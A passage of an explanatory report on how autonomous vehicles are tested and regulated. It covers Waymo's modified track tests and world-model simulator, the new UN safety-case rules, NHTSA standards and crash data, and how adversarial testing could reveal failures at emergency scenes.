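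The engineers then made the tests harder by adding taller vehicles, blocking the view underneath them, covering road signs and removing a junction from the test vehicle's digital map. In NHTSA's cut-in test, the car ahead merges and then brakes. The test vehicle needed only gentle braking at the original gaps of 10.7 and 7.5 metres, so the engineers reduced them to 6 and 3 metres.

The 3-metre version seems to be a serious test. If both cars are travelling at 40 km/h when the merge ends, and the car ahead then brakes to a stop at 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), a following vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² has to respond within about half a second to avoid a collision. Waymo's vehicle could gain time by predicting the lane change and slowing before it was complete. But passing the test at 3 metres does not show where the vehicle would begin to fail.

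The equipment limited how much harder the tests could become, because the platform carrying the soft car could not repeatedly brake harder than 0.5 g without damaging its wheels. Schnelle and colleagues calculated the worst injuries that each test could cause if the vehicle did nothing to avoid a crash. They found that even the modified tests between cars did not have a high probability of severe injury. Tests with cyclists had a greater potential for severe injury.

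The paper concluded that driver-assistance tests cannot be used to judge a vehicle like Waymo's, and recommended a programme of simulation and road testing that Waymo had developed. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, but its account of the unmodified tests supports it. A regulator that accepted a pass in the child test without checking whether the vehicle had detected the child early would learn little about the vehicle's emergency braking. Changing a test for one vehicle is also risky because, as the paper acknowledges, a special map could make the result unfair or misleading.

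### The Waymo World Model

Some scenarios are too dangerous or too rare for a track or a planned road test. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) announced a simulator that generates such scenarios with a neural network. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a large collection of videos and produces interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, a lorry blocking the road and an elephant.

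Engineers can control a scene by changing how Waymo's vehicle drives, by moving other road users or altering the road layout, or by describing the weather or the whole scene in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that Waymo's vehicle would have recorded. Another version generates longer scenes with much less computation.

The first kind of control lets the vehicle under test leave its recorded path. Waymo says that methods which only reconstruct the recorded scene fail when the new path is too different, but that its own model keeps the scene realistic.

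Waymo's announcement supports this with videos and interactive 3D views in which the scenes look convincing, but it gives no measurements of accuracy. A stronger test would be to run the driving software on recorded drives and on generated versions of the same drives, then compare when it detects each hazard and how hard it brakes. That would be possible for ordinary traffic and some near misses, but there may be no lidar recording of a tornado or an elephant to compare with. Engineers would then need another way to tell whether a failure came from the driving software or from the generated data.

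## What regulators ask for and what road failures reveal

Regulators must decide whether an autonomous vehicle may use public roads, and they rely largely on tests that its developer chose and ran. In June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, approved regulations that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) described as the first global ones for fully autonomous driving.

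### What the UN rules require

The forum approved two complementary texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement whose parties include the United States.

Neither text took effect everywhere at once. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. But a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still called Regulation 185 a draft. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that each country is expected to start bringing some or all of the Global Technical Regulation into national law, or to explain in writing why it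 cannot. China has already published a mandatory standard, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

Both texts require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, and must monitor its vehicles in service.

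The safety case has to cover nominal, critical and failure situations. Broadly, nominal situations are ordinary driving, critical ones may end in a crash unless the vehicle responds quickly, and failure situations involve a fault in the vehicle. In the cut-in example, a gap of 60 metres would be nominal and one of 20 metres critical. If the radar stopped working during the manoeuvre, that would be a failure situation.

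Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, noted that the draft required vehicles to obey traffic rules, react properly to emergency vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably, in addition to avoiding crashes. A vehicle must also recognize when it is about to leave its operational design domain and, if necessary, make a controlled stop.

Manufacturers choose the scenarios but must justify their choice. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" (ODD is the operational design domain). The manufacturer must also state its coverage target and how it measures coverage. Foretellix sells testing software, so it benefits if manufacturers take this requirement seriously, but the quoted wording supports its point that running many simulations is not enough.

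A manufacturer could still meet a coverage target and miss a serious fault. The boundaries of the design domain are conditions such as the start of heavy rain or the end of the motorway. In the cut-in example, the updated software fails on a dry road at normal speed, well inside those boundaries. Testers are likely to find that fault only if they also search for failures inside the boundaries.

### What simulation must show and what the authority checks

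Manufacturers can combine evidence from simulation, track tests and road driving, but must show that their virtual test environment is valid for the purpose. Under another paragraph, which Foretellix quotes, the assessor checks whether the three kinds of evidence together give enough coverage to support the safety case.

Combined coverage could discourage manufacturers from checking their simulators. Suppose a manufacturer has 100 types of scenario to cover and can run only ten on a track. It gets full coverage by simulating the other 90, but then no scenario has been run both ways, and nobody can tell how often the simulator is wrong. Simulating the same ten adds nothing to the coverage figure, but it provides some of the evidence needed to trust the other 90 results. An assessor should therefore check how many scenarios were run both ways as well as the total coverage.

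The authority reviews the management system and the safety case, and may run confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the choice of tests depends on the vehicle's design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider the manufacturer's description of the system and its safety claims. The tests may be virtual if they stay within what the simulator can represent.

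Confirmatory tests can expose a false claim, but a few of them give little information about how often the vehicle fails. If an assessor draws 20 scenarios at random and the vehicle passes them all, the formula from Weng and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 14% on its failure rate in such scenarios, at 95% confidence. An assessor who chooses tests from the safety case is also less likely to test a hazard the manufacturer overlooked. An authority could reduce this risk by reserving some tests for its own search, or for scenarios taken from other manufacturers' failures.

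### The choice against fixed tests

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, do contain performance requirements and tests, which the manufacturer's documents supplement.

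Developers might tune their vehicles to a fixed list, and a list suitable for a motorway lorry would be of little use for assessing a city taxi. But under the new approach, an authority needs enough expertise to find the weak points in an argument written by people who know the vehicle far better.

In its comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports welcomed much of the draft but made two serious criticisms. The first was that requiring a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver is insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers and regulators can apply. The cut-in example supports this objection, because the number of avoidable failures depended heavily on the assumed reaction time. Regulation 157 contains driver models for motorway systems, but draft guidance for the new rules lets each manufacturer explain its own approach.

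The second criticism was that a safety case could become merely a manufacturer's declaration that its own vehicle is safe. Consumer Reports asked for independent assessment by NHTSA or outside experts. This matters most in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mainly intervenes after they are on the road. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority examines the safety case before vehicles are on the road.

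Carmakers were more satisfied. Their international association, OICA, said the texts bridged different certification systems, though it wanted further harmonization. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

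The drafters were probably right to reject a fixed list as the main test. They could still add a standardized search, which would give an authority at least one result that does not depend on which evidence the manufacturer chooses.

### American standards that have to be objective

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that American vehicle safety standards are designed mainly around human drivers. Several of NHTSA's recent proposals would remove requirements that make little sense without a human driver, such as windscreen wiper rules for vehicles without manual controls. These changes would make such vehicles easier to sell but would add no test of how well the software drives.

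NHTSA began work on that question in March 2026. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency says it expects to establish one or more performance standards for automated driving. By law, these must be practicable and objective, and the test procedures must let manufacturers make sure their vehicles comply. The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation in June, but a requirement to drive like a careful human would need a precise test before it could become an American standard.

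A random or adversarial search does not fit these conditions easily. If a test requires a vehicle to pass all of 299 randomly drawn scenarios, a vehicle that fails one scenario in a thousand has a 74% chance of passing. The same vehicle could therefore pass one test and fail the next, and its manufacturer could not know the result in advance.

NHTSA could instead make the requirement apply to every scenario in a published set. In the cut-in example, the standard might require the vehicle to avoid a crash at every gap above 15.8 metres when the closing speed is 10 m/s. The manufacturer would know exactly what the vehicle has to do, and NHTSA could use any search method to look for violations. Anyone could check a failure by rerunning the scenario. NHTSA already adapts the fishhook manoeuvre to each vehicle, so a test can be objective without putting every vehicle through identical movements.

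The agency is also preparing guidance for the years before such standards exist. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* calls it the first major federal safety guidance for AV developers since 2017. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes an outline, probably of this guidance, that NHTSA sent to the UN drafting group in October. Its potential chapters include emergency responders, work zones and advanced testing methods.

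### What the crash figures count

Crash comparisons generally favour Waymo. At the rates in an independent study reported by TechSpot, Waymo's vehicles would be in 278 fewer crashes than human drivers over 100 million miles. Waymo's record is still too short to show how its rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers.

Other companies' safety is harder to judge. NHTSA requires them to report certain crashes, and from June to the end of 2025 it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the vehicles drove. Consumer Reports therefore asked NHTSA to collect mileage, and to record whether the vehicle had left its design domain or received remote help. The total is also a poor guide to trends because NHTSA stopped collecting reports of some types of crash in June 2025.

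NHTSA says its discussions with companies about these reports contributed to seven formal investigations and led to seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. These figures include driver-assistance systems. But companies file the reports only for crashes, so a robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance without touching it does not appear in them or raise the company's crash rate.

### Emergency scenes

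NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews in a letter to developers on 8 July. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognize or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", a term engineers use when a system has no broken part but cannot do what the situation requires.

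Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, wrote, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". That depends on whether one counts by vehicle or by fleet. Suppose a vehicle meets an emergency scene once every 20,000 miles, a figure invented for illustration. An individual driver might then go more than a year without seeing one, while a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter, roughly Waymo's recent pace, would meet 2,500, or about 27 a day. A developer planning a service of that size therefore has to treat them as routine.

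The UN rules also treat emergency vehicles as part of ordinary driving. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* says the driving system is always responsible for detecting and responding to them, and deletes examples that relied on remote staff. If the forum's guidance keeps this wording, a manufacturer could not blame a failure at an emergency scene on an operator who was supposed to step in.

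Reporting rules may still miss some of these failures. In April, the engineering body SAE pointed out that one part of the UN text does not require a report when a vehicle completes its controlled stop in an unsafe place. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the text does not define an unsafe place to stop, so a vehicle that stopped across the exit of a fire station could count as completing the manoeuvre successfully. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs, would make repeated departures from the driving requirements reportable, which could cover such cases. But even one blocked fire engine can be serious, and according to the proposal, some failures may reveal an unreasonable risk after a single report.

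### Which failures an adversary could have found

An adversary rewarded only for collisions would have found some of the failures in NHTSA's letter, but probably not the blocked ambulances. School buses, floods and roadworks raise similar problems for testers. The table shows what a search for collisions would find in each case and which requirement could replace or supplement it.

| Failure | Result of a search for collisions | Requirement that would reveal it |
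|---|---|---|
| Driving into an emergency scene | a crash, if people or equipment are in the way | stay outside the area closed by cones, flares or officers |
| Blocking an ambulance | nothing, if both vehicles stop in time | leave enough room to pass within a set time |
| Passing a stopped school bus | a crash only if a child is crossing | stop while the bus shows its red lights |
| Driving into a flooded street | nothing, unless the simulator includes deep water | stop before the water exceeds a set depth |
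| Entering a closed lane at roadworks | nothing, if the lane is empty | stay out of the closed lane |

A search can find a failure only if it is allowed to generate the scenario that causes it. A program that varies the gap and speed of a merging car will never produce a fire hose across the road, however many times it runs. Once someone adds emergency scenes as a type of scenario, an adversary could choose where the fire engines stand, how much smoke there is and when a firefighter steps into the road. These tests also need realistic sensor data, because a simplified simulator would miss a failure to recognize cones.

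For school buses, a collision search works if the adversary controls a child, but it is much quicker to test whether the vehicle obeys the rule against passing a stopped bus. Suppose the bus stops for 20 seconds and a child is in the vehicle's path for one of those seconds. A vehicle that ignores the bus and passes at a random moment breaks the rule in every run but meets the child in only about one run in 20.

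Tests for whether a vehicle blocks an ambulance need a different definition of failure, because a stationary vehicle looks safe by most of the usual measures. In the lane-change experiment by Chen and colleagues, the rule-based driver avoided most crashes by staying in its lane. A check for vehicles that stop moving, like the one Kim and colleagues used on Apollo, is closer to what testers need, but it would not distinguish a vehicle waiting correctly at the kerb from one waiting in the ambulance's path.

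A score for this requirement could use the width of the passage that the vehicle leaves:

score = widest passage left within 10 seconds − width the ambulance needs

If the ambulance needs 3.0 metres and the vehicle leaves 2.4, the score is −0.6 metres and the run counts as a failure. The same run could count as safe under a score based on distance if the two vehicles stayed five metres apart throughout. The new score is graded, like the robustness scores for collisions, so a search can use it to find the street layouts and traffic in which the vehicle leaves the least room.

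Testers could also measure the delay and compare it with a reference driver in the same scenario:

avoidable delay = ambulance's time with the vehicle under test − its time with the reference driver

For example, if an ambulance takes 45 seconds to get through a crowded junction when the reference driver is there and 125 seconds when the vehicle under test is there instead, the avoidable delay is 80 seconds. The subtraction removes delays that nobody could have prevented, such as those caused by a queue on both sides. To build the reference driver, testers would first need data on what careful drivers do to make way for a siren.

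An adversary that also controlled the ambulance might exploit this score by making the ambulance wait behind the vehicle under test when there was room to drive around. Testers would have to limit the ambulance to what a trained driver would plausibly do, just as they limit the cars in a cut-in test. They would also have to let it drive through red lights and on the wrong side of the road, as real ambulances do, even though a filter trained on ordinary traffic might exclude those movements.

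### Whether a low crash rate is enough

There is a strong case for judging a fleet by its average crash rate, because each prevented crash spares someone harm, even if the fleet's vehicles respond badly at fire scenes. If regulators took a fleet off the road because of a few conspicuous failures, some of its passengers would travel with human drivers instead, who crash more often. Regulators may also give too much weight to failures that seem strange or make the news.

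A rough calculation shows how large the other harms would have to be to outweigh the crashes avoided. If a fleet obstructed an emergency response once per million miles, again an invented figure, then in 100 million miles it would cause 100 obstructions and, at the rates reported by TechSpot, avoid 278 crashes. The obstructions would do more harm only if the average obstruction were more than about 2.8 times as harmful as the average crash. Most obstructions probably cause only short delays and most crashes damage only vehicles, but either can kill someone. Settling the matter would require the real number of obstructions and the delay each one caused, which NHTSA's letter does not include.

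Those who give more weight to individual failures can point out that a crash rate leaves out this harm. If a patient dies because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death does not appear in the robotaxi's crash statistics. The harm may also fall on people who never chose to use the service. And all the vehicles in a fleet may share a fault. If five reach a street that firefighters have just closed, all five may stop in the same wrong place, whereas five human drivers would probably do different things.

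A low crash rate is a good reason to let a fleet keep operating while its developer corrects a fault, provided the fault is not causing greater harm. It does not justify leaving the fault in place, because the developer can usually correct the behaviour at emergency scenes without raising the crash rate. NHTSA's letter is consistent with this. The agency did not order developers' vehicles off the road, but it told developers to concentrate resources on the problem immediately and called them to meetings by the end of July, with enforcement to follow for those that did not address significant safety concerns.
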